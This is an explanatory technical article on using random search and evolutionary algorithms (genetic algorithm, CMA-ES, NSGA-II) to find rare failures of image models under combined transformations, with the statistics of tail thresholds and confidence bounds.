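# Random search and evolutionary search for finding a model's rare failures

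## What is being searched, and what makes a failure rare?

Random search and evolutionary search are methods for finding the conditions under which a machine-learning model fails. In random search, a tester draws candidate conditions independently from a fixed distribution, measures the harm each one does, and keeps the most harmful. In evolutionary search, the tester keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining and altering the more harmful members. Engineers use these methods when a model scores well on ordinary test data but they suspect that some unusual combination of changes to the input would make it fail badly.

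The standard example is an image classifier, and the changes are ones a camera or photo editor makes, such as more brightness, less contrast or a red tint. Robustness benchmarks have mostly applied such changes one at a time. The well-known ImageNet-C benchmark applies 19 kinds of corruption separately, each at five severities. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) argues that degradations in real use tend to occur together, and that testing single changes misses how they interact. But there are soon too many combinations to test them all, so the tester has to choose which ones to try.

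### The optimisation problem

Both methods treat the model as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose internal workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box methods use the system's internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. They work on small neural networks but generally not on those with millions or billions of parameters. Black-box testing does not provide such a proof; each further sample without a failure raises confidence in the model, but an untested input may still cause one.

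Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, gave the search a compact mathematical form. It starts from a transformation set, written 𝕋. Each member of 𝕋 is a pair: an image operation and a strength, such as "brightness, up 6%". The tester then fixes a length N and strings N of these pairs together into a transformation tuple

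T = (t₁, t₂, …, t_N),

which means: apply t₁ to the image, apply t₂ to the result, and so on to t_N. Order counts, and the same pair may appear twice. The set of all such tuples, 𝕋_N, is the space to search.

To compare tuples the tester needs a score, which Volpi and Murino call the fitness function. For a model M and a set D of labelled images it is

f(M, T, D) = (images in D that M labels correctly after T) ÷ (all images in D),

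which is simply accuracy on the transformed images. The problem is to find the tuple T in 𝕋_N that makes f(M, T, D) as small as possible. "Fitness" is a slightly awkward word for this, since the fittest tuple is the one that leaves the model with the lowest accuracy.

Suppose D holds 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and T darkens an image, lowers its contrast and adds red. The tester applies T to all 1,000 pictures and runs the model on each. If the model gets 430 right, f = 0.43. This single evaluation of f takes 1,000 model runs. For other tasks, only the score changes. Volpi and Murino used the share of pixels labelled correctly for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They also ran the search on a face-detection program, knowing only whether it reported a face in each picture.

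The search applies the same tuple to every image in D, whereas in most work on adversarial examples an attacker tailors a change to one input. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks* (Madan et al., 2025) searches case by case for a camera position or lighting change that produces an error, and succeeds in over 71% of cases with the camera and 42% with the lighting. Those figures measure how often some nearby change can spoil a given case, not whether any one change would spoil many cases at once. Volpi and Murino study a shift in the whole distribution of inputs, such as when a site's users all start applying the same filter.

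Scoring over a whole set of images also lets the tester see that one tuple is worse than another even when neither is disastrous, because a thousand images give a graded number while a single image gives only a yes or a no. Corso and colleagues make the general point that random trials become inefficient or hopeless when failures are rare, and that a measure of how close the system came to failing, which they call a cost function, can steer the search. The drawback is that the score depends on D as well as on the model, so a tuple that causes severe failures on one sample of images may do a little less damage on another.

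The formula has no term that requires the picture to stay recognisable. Volpi and Murino acknowledge this, and rely on simple colour operations and short tuples to keep it recognisable.

### Counting the space

Volpi and Murino's full transformation set has ten operations. Autocontrast, sharpness, brightness, colour, contrast and solarize (which inverts pixel values above a threshold) have 20 strengths each. Three operations add a value to the red, green or blue channel and have 30 strengths each. Conversion to grayscale has one. This gives 6 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 = 211 pairs of operation and strength.

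Each of the N places in a tuple can hold any of the 211 pairs, so the space contains 211^N tuples. That is about 9.4 million for N = 3 and 4.2 × 10¹¹ for N = 5, which the paper rounds loosely to 10⁶ and 10¹². Only the experiment on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, used all 211 pairs, with N = 3. The other experiments dropped one or two operations, so their spaces are smaller than 211^N. The table gives the size of each space, calculated from the settings that Volpi and Murino list.

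| Model under test | Pairs | N | Tuples in the space | Worst 0.1% of tuples | Images per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 211 | 3 | 9.4 million | 9,394 | 1,000 |
| Face detector | 191 | 3 | 7.0 million | 6,968 | 1,000 |
| Face detector | 191 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 254 million | 1,000 |
| Object classifier (CIFAR-10) | 190 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 248 million | 10,000 |
| Street-scene labelling (CamVid) | 190 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 248 million | 30 |

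Trying every tuple on the digit classifier would take 9.4 billion model runs, which is a lot for a small experiment but might still be possible because the network is tiny. For the face detector with N = 5, it would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ runs, which is impractical. A search with a thousand evaluations would test one in every 250 billion of those tuples.

Arif and colleagues search a smaller space. They use four kinds of perturbation with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, and apply them in a fixed order with no repeats, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. Like Volpi and Murino, they score each configuration on a whole test set, but they can score all of them, so they know the true minimum accuracy before they test how quickly a search finds it. In Volpi and Murino's setting nobody knows the true minimum, so comparing two searches shows which found the lower accuracy, but not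 how much lower it could have gone.

The usual reason to search is still that enumerating every case takes too much computation. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm for this reason, to look for combinations of geometric changes that mislead the vision systems of underwater robots.

### Rare to draw, and still numerous

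A tester who draws tuples at random must say how. The rule for drawing them is the sampling distribution; write q(T) for the probability that it assigns to tuple T. Volpi and Murino draw uniformly, so for the digit classifier every tuple has the same probability, one in 9,393,931. The probability of landing on a tuple that pushes accuracy down to some level a or below is then

P(a) = the sum of q(T) over all tuples T with f(M, T, D) ≤ a.

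Under uniform sampling, P(a) is the number of tuples that bring the model's accuracy below a, divided by 9,393,931. The tail is the part of the distribution where a is low and P(a) is small, and a failure is rare if P(a) is below a chosen level. Volpi and Murino set that level at 0.1%. They drew 10,000 tuples for a digit classifier that is 99.3% accurate on clean images, plotted the resulting accuracies, and marked the accuracy that only one draw in a thousand falls below. The plot shows that most tuples barely reduce the classifier's accuracy, while a small number reduce it severely.

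In a space of 9.4 million tuples, one in a thousand is about 9,400 tuples. With five places and all 211 pairs, that share would be about 418 million. A failure can therefore be hard to hit by chance and still exist in thousands of versions. In Arif and colleagues' space of 1,296 configurations, the worst 0.1% is only about one configuration, so you can't tell from a percentage alone how hard the tail is to search.

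The 9,400 tuples may represent far fewer distinct weaknesses. Volpi and Murino list two ranges for brightness, and 20 levels spread evenly over the wider one, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original, are only about 0.04 apart. If a tuple of three different operations does serious damage, the tuples one level away probably do much the same. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a weakness extends three levels either way for each operation, and that the order of the operations makes no difference. It then accounts for 7 × 7 × 7 × 6 = 2,058 tuples, and fewer than five such weaknesses would fill the entire 0.1% tail. The real number could be one or several hundred, and it cannot be worked out from the size of the tail.

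### Rare under which distribution?

The uniform draw is a convenience, but it affects how rare a failure is. It is uniform over pairs of operation and strength, so an operation with more strengths turns up more often. Each colour channel fills a given place in the tuple with probability 30/211, or 14%. Grayscale has only one strength, so its probability is 1/211 (under 0.5%), and only 1.4% of three-place tuples contain it. If the tester instead picked one of the ten operations with equal probability and then picked a strength, grayscale would appear in 27% of tuples. Any failure that depends on grayscale would become roughly nineteen times as common, with no change to the model, the images or the list of transformations.

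Neither figure reflects how often people give the model grayscale pictures. Volpi and Murino remark that trouble with some grayscale tones might not matter for a street camera but might matter for a social network. The tuple's probability under q is the same in both cases.

Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for the distribution that q leaves out, which gives the probabilities of inputs and conditions in actual use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines a classifier's probability of misclassification per input as the total weight that the operational profile gives to the inputs the classifier gets wrong. The formula has the same form as P(a) above, but its weights come from actual use instead of Volpi and Murino's random-number generator.

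Faults can differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that a tester of neural networks who ignores the operational profile is likely to use the testing budget on failures that users will hardly ever meet.

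The uniform distribution is still useful despite this limitation, because the operational profile is often unknown, especially before release, and a uniform draw at least gives every listed combination the same chance. A rate of 0.1% under this distribution means that 0.1% of the tuples that could be built from this list, at these strengths, bring accuracy down this far on these images, which does not justify saying that "the model fails this badly in 0.1% of cases".

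### Three goals

"Finding a model's rare failures" can mean three things, and a method that is good for one may be poor for another.

The tester may want to find the worst failure, which is the tuple with the lowest f. Volpi and Murino pose the problem this way. The tester may instead want to find the range of failures. This requires a criterion for failure, such as accuracy below 50%. The set of all tuples that meet the criterion is the failure region, and the tester looks for as many distinct parts of it as possible. Or the tester may want to know the probability of failure, which is the total weight of that region under a stated distribution.

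The answers can differ widely, as two imaginary digit classifiers illustrate. Classifier A drops to 5% accuracy under exactly one tuple and stays above 90% under all the others. Classifier B never falls below 45%, but it falls to about that level under 940,000 tuples. By worst failure, A is much more fragile. By probability of failure under uniform sampling, B is worse by a factor of 940,000, since a random draw makes it fail one time in ten. As for range, A has one failure to repair, while B may have a single broad weakness or dozens of unrelated ones, and an engineer couldn't tell which from its minimum accuracy or its failure probability.

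Research on robustness to small perturbations of individual inputs makes a similar distinction. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) contrasts adversarial robustness, which concerns the most damaging perturbation within a permitted size, with probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. This probability, too, is defined only for a stated distribution of perturbations.

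Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles divide the work somewhat differently. Corso and colleagues list falsification (find any failure), most-likely failure analysis (find the failure with the highest probability in the environment) and failure probability estimation. Only estimation applies here unchanged. Falsification stops at any violation, however mild, whereas Volpi and Murino's problem is to find the worst one. The most likely failure has no useful meaning under a uniform distribution, because every failing tuple is equally likely.

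Those tasks do not include finding the range of failures, though practitioners plainly want it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification methods because they tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, list mapping every failure region as a separate aim from estimating the probability of failure. Arif and colleagues also want the whole Pareto front, meaning every configuration that no alternative beats on one measure, damage or resemblance to the original, without doing worse on the other. They score a search by the share of that front it recovers, so a search that found only the most damaging configuration would get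 almost no credit.

Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the probability of failure can also cover the other tasks, because a tester who does it properly learns how failures are distributed and can then identify an example failure and the most likely one. This works for their runway detector, which either sees the runway or misses it. It works less well for a graded score such as accuracy, because a good estimate of how often accuracy drops below 50% may rest on hundreds of tuples near 48% and none near 10%. Inferring the probability of failure from a search for failures is even less reliable. A search that seeks out damaging tuples will find them far more often than q would produce them, so the share of failures among its evaluations doesn't estimate P(a) unless the tester corrects for how the search chose the tuples.

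## How do random search and evolutionary search work?

Random search draws every tuple from q. Evolutionary search draws its first batch from q, then builds nearly all later tuples from ones it has already scored. Most of the differences between the two searches follow from this.

### Random search

Volpi and Murino write random search as a short loop. The tester chooses a number of draws K, sets the record for lowest accuracy to 1, and then does the following K times:

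1. Draw a tuple T uniformly from 𝕋_N.
2. Compute its accuracy, f(M, T, D).
3. If this accuracy beats the record, store T and its accuracy as the new record.

At the end, the tester reports the stored tuple. The tester has to set only K and the sampling distribution. No draw depends on the result of another, so the tester can run all K evaluations at once on separate machines, or stop and add more later. The loop doesn't check for repeats, but in the digit classifier's space of 9.4 million tuples, only about five of 10,000 draws should repeat an earlier one.

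Volpi and Murino give three reasons for trying random search. It is the simplest method available, it has been a hard baseline to beat in tuning training settings and designing network architectures, and it shows how random transformations affect a model. For that last purpose the tester needs all K accuracies and not just the lowest. The share of draws at or below a chosen accuracy a,

(number of draws with f ≤ a) ÷ K,

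is an unbiased estimate of P(a). If 150 of 10,000 draws leave the classifier at 50% accuracy or less, the estimate of P(0.5) is 1.5%. The same list of accuracies gives estimates for 80% or 20% without another model run.

Random search estimates the worst case by taking the lowest accuracy among K draws. This can't be below the true minimum on the same images, so random search, like any search, either finds the worst tuple or understates the damage. Unlike other searches, random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next tuple. If the 400th tuple brings accuracy down to 20%, the 401st is as likely as ever to be harmless.

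### The genetic algorithm

Volpi and Murino's evolutionary method is a simple genetic algorithm. It holds a population of P tuples at a time, and each round that replaces the population with a new one is a generation. Confusingly, K now stands for the number of generations. The steps are:

1. **Initial population.** Draw P tuples uniformly from 𝕋_N and score each one.
2. **Selection.** Sample P/2 parents from the population, giving each tuple a probability proportional to 1/f. Then sample a second group of P/2 parents in the same way.
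3. **Crossover.** Pair the two groups off. For each pair, draw a cut point n between 1 and N and swap everything after place n. Parents (t₁, …, t_N) and (u₁, …, u_N) produce the children (t₁, …, t_n, u_{n+1}, …, u_N) and (u₁, …, u_n, t_{n+1}, …, t_N).
4. **Mutation.** Go through every element of every child and, with probability η, replace it with a pair of operation and strength drawn from 𝕋. Volpi and Murino set η to 0.1.
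5. **Re-evaluation.** Score the P children, which now become the population.
6. **Stored best.** If a child has a lower accuracy than the record, store it.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat K times.

The children replace their parents completely, so the population can get worse from one generation to the next. The algorithm therefore stores the best candidate found so far, so that it isn't lost. The printed algorithm updates this record only after scoring a generation of children, so members of the initial population can be parents but can never be returned as the answer. *augment.py*, another group's version of the algorithm on GitHub, does record the best of the initial population. The difference is small with 99 generations of ten.

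Mutation picks a replacement without regard to how similar it is to the original element. When it replaces "brightness, up 6%", the next brightness level and a strong blue tint each have a 1 in 211 chance of being chosen. Crossover doesn't adjust strengths, and it never moves an element to a different place in the tuple. Neighbouring strengths probably do similar damage, but the algorithm has no step that takes a harmful tuple and tries slightly stronger or weaker versions of it.

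### One generation by hand

Take a population of four tuples with three elements each. All the accuracies in this example are invented.

| Tuple | Elements, in order | Accuracy f | 1/f | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sharpness up, colour down, brightness up | 0.96 | 1.04 | 16% |
| B | red up, autocontrast, sharpness down | 0.80 | 1.25 | 19% |
| C | brightness down, green up, contrast up | 0.60 | 1.67 | 26% |
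| D | contrast down, colour up, blue up | 0.40 | 2.50 | 39% |

Each tuple's chance of selection is its 1/f divided by 6.46, the sum of all the 1/f values. Suppose the draws give D and B for the first group of parents and C and D for the second, so that D is selected twice and A is not selected.

D now pairs with C, with the cut after the first place. Their children are (contrast down, green up, contrast up) and (brightness down, colour up, blue up). B pairs with D, with the cut after the second place. Their children are (red up, autocontrast, blue up) and (contrast down, colour up, sharpness down).

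The four children have twelve elements, so at a mutation rate of 0.1 the tester should expect about one change. Say it turns "colour up" in the second child into "red up". The tester then scores the children:

| Child | Elements, in order | Accuracy f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | contrast down, green up, contrast up | 0.70 |
| 2 | brightness down, red up, blue up | 0.25 |
| 3 | red up, autocontrast, blue up | 0.85 |
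| 4 | contrast down, colour up, sharpness down | 0.45 |

Child 2 becomes the stored best. The average accuracy of the population has fallen from 0.69 to 0.56, even though children 1 and 3 reduce accuracy less than either of their parents. D is no longer in the population. If child 2's accuracy had been 0.55, the printed algorithm would have stored child 4 at 0.45 and lost D's 0.40.

### What a run costs

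The initial population takes P evaluations and each of the K generations takes another P, so a run costs

P + PK = P(K + 1) evaluations.

With Volpi and Murino's settings for the digit classifier, P = 10 and K = 99, the search makes 10 × 100 = 1,000 evaluations. At 1,000 images per evaluation, that is a million model runs. Selection, crossover and mutation only change short lists, so they take almost no compute. A tester who restarts the algorithm from new populations has to count every run, so six runs at these settings take 6,000 evaluations.

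Some of those evaluations repeat a tuple that has already been scored. If the cut point is N, there is nothing after it to swap, so the children are copies of their parents. For N = 3 this happens a third of the time. Mutation then leaves a copy unchanged with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so at least 24% of children are exact repeats of a parent, about 240 over a 1,000-evaluation run. Scoring them again on the same images gives the tester no new information. Arif and colleagues' search also revisits settings, but it caches the earlier scores and reuses them.

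Random search also tries many more new pairs than evolutionary search. A thousand random draws of three-element tuples sample 3,000 pairs from 𝕋, while the evolutionary run samples 30 for its initial population and then, on average, 297 more through mutation. The evolutionary run mostly recombines pairs it already has, which helps only if pairs from damaging tuples tend to do damage in other tuples too.

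### How strongly selection favours damaging tuples

Weighting by 1/f has little effect while all the accuracies are high. For example, a population of ten might contain nine tuples that leave the classifier at 99% accuracy and one that lowers it further. If each parent were chosen uniformly at random, that one tuple would have a 10% chance of being chosen each time. The table shows its chance under Volpi and Murino's rule and under the rule in *augment.py*, which weights each tuple by 1 − f.

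| Accuracy under the damaging tuple | Chance per draw, weight 1/f | Chance per draw, weight 1 − f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.50 | 18.0% | 84.7% |
| 0.10 | 52.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 91.7% |

If a tuple has a 10% error rate and the rest have 1%, it gets barely more than an equal share under 1/f but more than half under 1 − f. Selection by 1/f becomes strong only when accuracy is near zero. A drop from 10% accuracy to 5% doubles a tuple's weight under 1/f but raises it by less than 6% under 1 − f.

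Both rules are forms of fitness-proportionate selection. The lecture notes *Evolutionary Computing* warn that this kind of selection only weakly favors fitter members when scores are similar, and that one very fit member can rapidly take over a much weaker population. According to the notes, the first problem occurs at the end of a run, when the population has converged. With 1/f and an accurate classifier, it occurs at the start, because most random tuples hardly reduce accuracy and so have similar scores. Until a tuple reduces accuracy substantially, the algorithm recombines its initial population almost without regard to score.

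A takeover also makes crossover less useful. If one tuple fills nine in ten of the parents' places, most pairs consist of two identical parents, for which crossover changes nothing and only mutation can produce new tuples. The weight 1/f is undefined at f = 0, and *augment.py* stops when accuracy reaches zero. The strength levels the search chooses in that file have no effect on the images, because each operation applies a random jitter within a fixed range.

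### CMA-ES and NSGA-II

Some settings, such as the position of a camera, are continuous numbers and not items on a list. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is an evolutionary method for such settings. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it, each generation consists of λ independent draws from a normal distribution,

x = m + σ · N(0, C),

where m is the centre of the search, σ the overall step size, and C a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. After scoring them, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones. It changes C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely; if images that are both darker and flatter do the most damage, the cloud stretches in that direction. It raises σ when successive moves of the centre point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. Only the ranking of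 the scores matters, so the choice between 1/f and 1 − f would make no difference. Hansen notes that step-size control keeps the population from converging too early but does not stop the search from ending in a local optimum, a point worse than all its neighbours but not the worst overall. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, use CMA-ES to search camera and lighting parameters, starting from a picture that the model classifies correctly.

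NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) searches for candidates that do well on more than one objective, such as high damage and high fidelity. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, and Zheng and Doerr (2021) set out its steps in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates get rank 1. Those that are undominated once rank 1 is removed get rank 2, and so on. Ties within a rank go to the candidate with the larger crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the candidates by score and divides the gap between each candidate's two neighbours by the full range of scores. A candidate's crowding distance is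 the sum of these values over all objectives. If five candidates have damage scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, the one at 0.55 gets 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 for damage, and the one at 0.50 gets 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 0.56. The candidates with the lowest and highest scores get infinity.

In each generation, NSGA-II combines N parents and N children and keeps the best N, by rank first and then by crowding distance. A good parent can therefore survive, while in Volpi and Murino's algorithm only a copy of it can. Arif and colleagues use NSGA-II with a population of 110. Their mutation step changes severity levels by a limited amount and rounds to a whole level, so unlike Volpi and Murino's it can make small adjustments.

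NSGA-II can still lose part of the Pareto front after finding it. Zheng and Doerr prove this for a simple artificial problem and a version of the algorithm without crossover. If the population is the same size as the front, it almost certainly misses a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations that grows exponentially with problem size. In their experiments, the missing part was around 20% on that problem and 40% on another. A population four times the size of the front is enough to prevent the loss on both. Testers usually don't know how large the front is, so they can't check in advance whether their population is that large.

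### Why evolved candidates give no failure rate

Because a guided search is steered toward failures, the share of failures among its samples does not estimate P(a). The generation worked by hand shows how heavily the algorithm can oversample failures related to D and undersample unrelated ones. Under uniform sampling from the digit classifier's space, the next tuple has a one in 9.4 million chance of being exactly D. Once D is in the population of four, a given child has about a one in six chance of being an exact copy of it. A tuple that shares no element in the same place with any member of the population can arise only if all three elements of a child mutate. That happens with probability 0.1³, so such a tuple is a thousand times less likely than under q.

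Evolved tuples also depend on one another. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 evaluations in an evolutionary run have accuracy below 50%. Those 400 may all descend from one tuple found by chance in the third generation, and many may be copies of each other. If random search produced 400 failures in 1,000 draws, we could estimate P(0.5) at about 40%, because the draws are independent. For the evolutionary run, P(0.5) could just as well be 0.1%. Averaging over many restarts would not help, because every restart is biased toward failures.

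CMA-ES has the same problem, though it looks milder. Its draws within a generation are independent, but they come from the current normal distribution, which the algorithm has shifted towards failure. Madan and colleagues trained models on artificial data, with two classes of points drawn from two separate uniform distributions. The models classified over 99% of fresh random points correctly. Yet until the training set became very large, the search found a misclassified point near almost every correctly classified one, and still inside the distribution. These results are compatible because the error rate measures how often random draws fail, while the search's success rate measures how often it can find a failure near a given starting point.

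Only the initial population of Volpi and Murino's evolutionary run can serve directly as a random sample, because it is drawn from q. It has ten tuples out of 1,000 evaluations, or sixty over six restarts, which is far too few to learn anything useful about a failure with a probability of 0.1%.

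## How should the probability threshold for a rare failure be set?

Random search produces a list of accuracies, from which the tester can estimate P(a), the probability of drawing a tuple that leaves accuracy at or below a. The tester can then set either a quantile threshold or an outcome threshold. To set a quantile threshold, the tester fixes a probability, such as 0.1%, and looks up the corresponding accuracy. An outcome threshold starts from an unacceptable accuracy, such as 50%, and the tester estimates how likely a random tuple is to bring accuracy that low.

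### Quantile thresholds and outcome thresholds

Volpi and Murino use a quantile threshold, which can be set without deciding what accuracy is tolerable. It also gives a scale for judging a search. Finding a tuple that lowers accuracy to 20% is a considerable achievement if only one random tuple in 100,000 does the same, but not if one in ten does.

A quantile threshold can't serve as a pass mark because every model has a worst 0.1%. Volpi and Murino retrained their digit classifier on damaging tuples found by evolutionary search. The lowest accuracy in 10,000 random draws averaged 97.9% across six retrained networks. Those networks still have a worst 0.1% of tuples, but these tuples do almost no harm.

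An outcome threshold suits a decision about release because it is based on something the user cares about. It also allows a fair comparison of two versions of a model, since it stays fixed while a quantile would change with each version. However, the probability of failure may be too small to measure. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines a rare event as a model's output reaching a level γ. For the class of models studied, with normally distributed inputs, the probability of the event shrinks exponentially as γ rises. A somewhat higher threshold can therefore multiply the number of random tests needed.

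*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two thresholds come from the same curve, read in opposite directions. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A quantile threshold is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. An outcome threshold is a fixed elicitation probability, and the paper calls the share of queries above it the behaviour frequency. If one query in 5,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.5, the behaviour frequency at 0.5 is 1/5,000, and the quantile for n = 5,000 is 0.5.

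Jones and colleagues set n to the number of queries the model will receive in use, because the worst of n queries will fall roughly in the top 1/n. By that reasoning, a 0.1% line would suit a model that will meet about a thousand random tuples. Volpi and Murino give no reason for choosing 0.1%. They may have chosen it only because it is a round number that puts ten of their 10,000 draws at or below the line.

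### How uncertain is an estimated line?

Volpi and Murino write that accuracies below their line have a probability of less than 0.1%. The line is an estimate, because it is the tenth-lowest of 10,000 accuracies and another 10,000 draws would give a different value.

The theory of order statistics, which deals with the ranked values of a sample, gives the size of the error. Give each draw a position u, the share of the sampling distribution that does at least as much damage as that draw. A draw has a 1% chance of landing in the worst 1%, a 2% chance of landing in the worst 2%, and so on. Positions therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the accuracies look like. (Accuracy on 1,000 images moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so some draws tie, which can make the true share slightly larger.)

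The tenth-lowest accuracy has a position above u only if nine or fewer of the draws landed in the worst u. In general, for the kth-lowest of n draws,

Pr(position > u) = Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws from n. This is an ordinary binomial probability. With 10,000 draws, the tester expects 17 in the worst 0.17%, and the chance of getting nine or fewer is about 2.5%. In the worst 0.048% the tester expects about five, and the chance of getting ten or more is also about 2.5%. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.17%. So the accuracy at the line might be one that a random tuple reaches once in 2,000 draws, or once in 600.

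| Random draws | Draw that marks the 0.1% line | True tail probability, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | lowest | 0.0025% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10th lowest | 0.048% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100th lowest | 0.081% to 0.12% |

With 1,000 draws, the upper end of the interval is almost 150 times the lower end, so the lowest accuracy in such a sample is a poor basis for setting the threshold.

A tester may want a one-sided guarantee that no more than 0.1% of the sampling distribution lies below the threshold. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes the classical method, which Wilks published in 1941. The tester sets the threshold at the kth-lowest draw, using the largest k for which the chance of getting at least k draws in the worst 0.1% is at least 95%. For 10,000 draws, k is 5, so a careful tester would use the fifth-lowest draw. The tenth-lowest gives only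 about 54% confidence.

According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced Wilks' method to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. A common standard there is 95% confidence about the 95% quantile, and 59 simulation runs are enough to meet it. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that the result is not repeatable, since a new set of runs can produce a considerably different maximum. It proposes a variant of the Clopper-Pearson method, described below, which counts cases on either side of a fixed limit. This amounts to preferring an outcome threshold. The objection is serious when a single extreme run sets the threshold, and it weakens as more draws fall beyond it.

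### The chance of reaching the tail

Let p be the probability of the tail. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw reaches the tail is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Random draws | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 310 | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
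| 2,995 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the tail has probability p, random search takes 1/p draws on average to reach it for the first time, which is 1,000 draws for the 0.1% tail. But 1,000 draws miss the tail 37% of the time, and a tester who wants to be 95% sure of reaching it needs 2,995.

Passing a 0.1% threshold within 1,000 evaluations is weak evidence that a search is better than chance, because random search would do so in nearly two attempts out of three. The table includes a row for 310 draws because Volpi and Murino's evolutionary search passes the threshold after about that many evaluations on average. Random search would have passed it by then with a probability of 27%. For 1,000 random draws to pass only 5% of the time, the threshold would have to be about 0.005%, and a tester who wants ten draws beyond that threshold to estimate it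 would need nearly 200,000 draws in total.

Errors in the line affect these figures. If the true tail probability at Volpi and Murino's line is 0.048%, 310 random draws have a 14% chance of reaching it. If it is 0.17%, the chance is 41%.

### When no failure appears

The same formula, read backwards, shows what a clean run is worth. Suppose the tester has fixed an outcome threshold of 50% accuracy, draws 1,000 tuples at random, and sees no failure. The probability of failure could still be above zero. The tester can rule out any p so large that a clean run would have been unlikely, and the convention is to call it unlikely below 5%. The largest p that survives satisfies

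(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse reaction. For a simpler version, take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 clean draws it gives an upper limit of 0.3%, and the exact value is 0.299%. A clean run of 1,000 therefore can't support a claim that failures have a probability below 0.1%. That claim takes 2,995 clean draws, the same number as in the table, because both calculations find how many draws give a 95% chance of hitting a failure with a probability of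 0.1%.

Published tests are often too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing language models, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each prompt harmfully would still give no harmful answers 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time for a model with a 1% chance. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

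If some draws do fail, the tester needs the general method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write it out. For x failures in n independent draws, the 95% limits p_L and p_U are the solutions of

Σ C(n, j) p_Lʲ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from x to n,

Σ C(n, j) p_Uʲ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from 0 to x.

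If the true rate were at the lower limit, x or more failures would have been surprising, and if it were at the upper limit, x or fewer would have been. The results for 10,000 draws are as follows.

| Failures in 10,000 draws | Estimate of P(a) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 1.27% to 1.76% |

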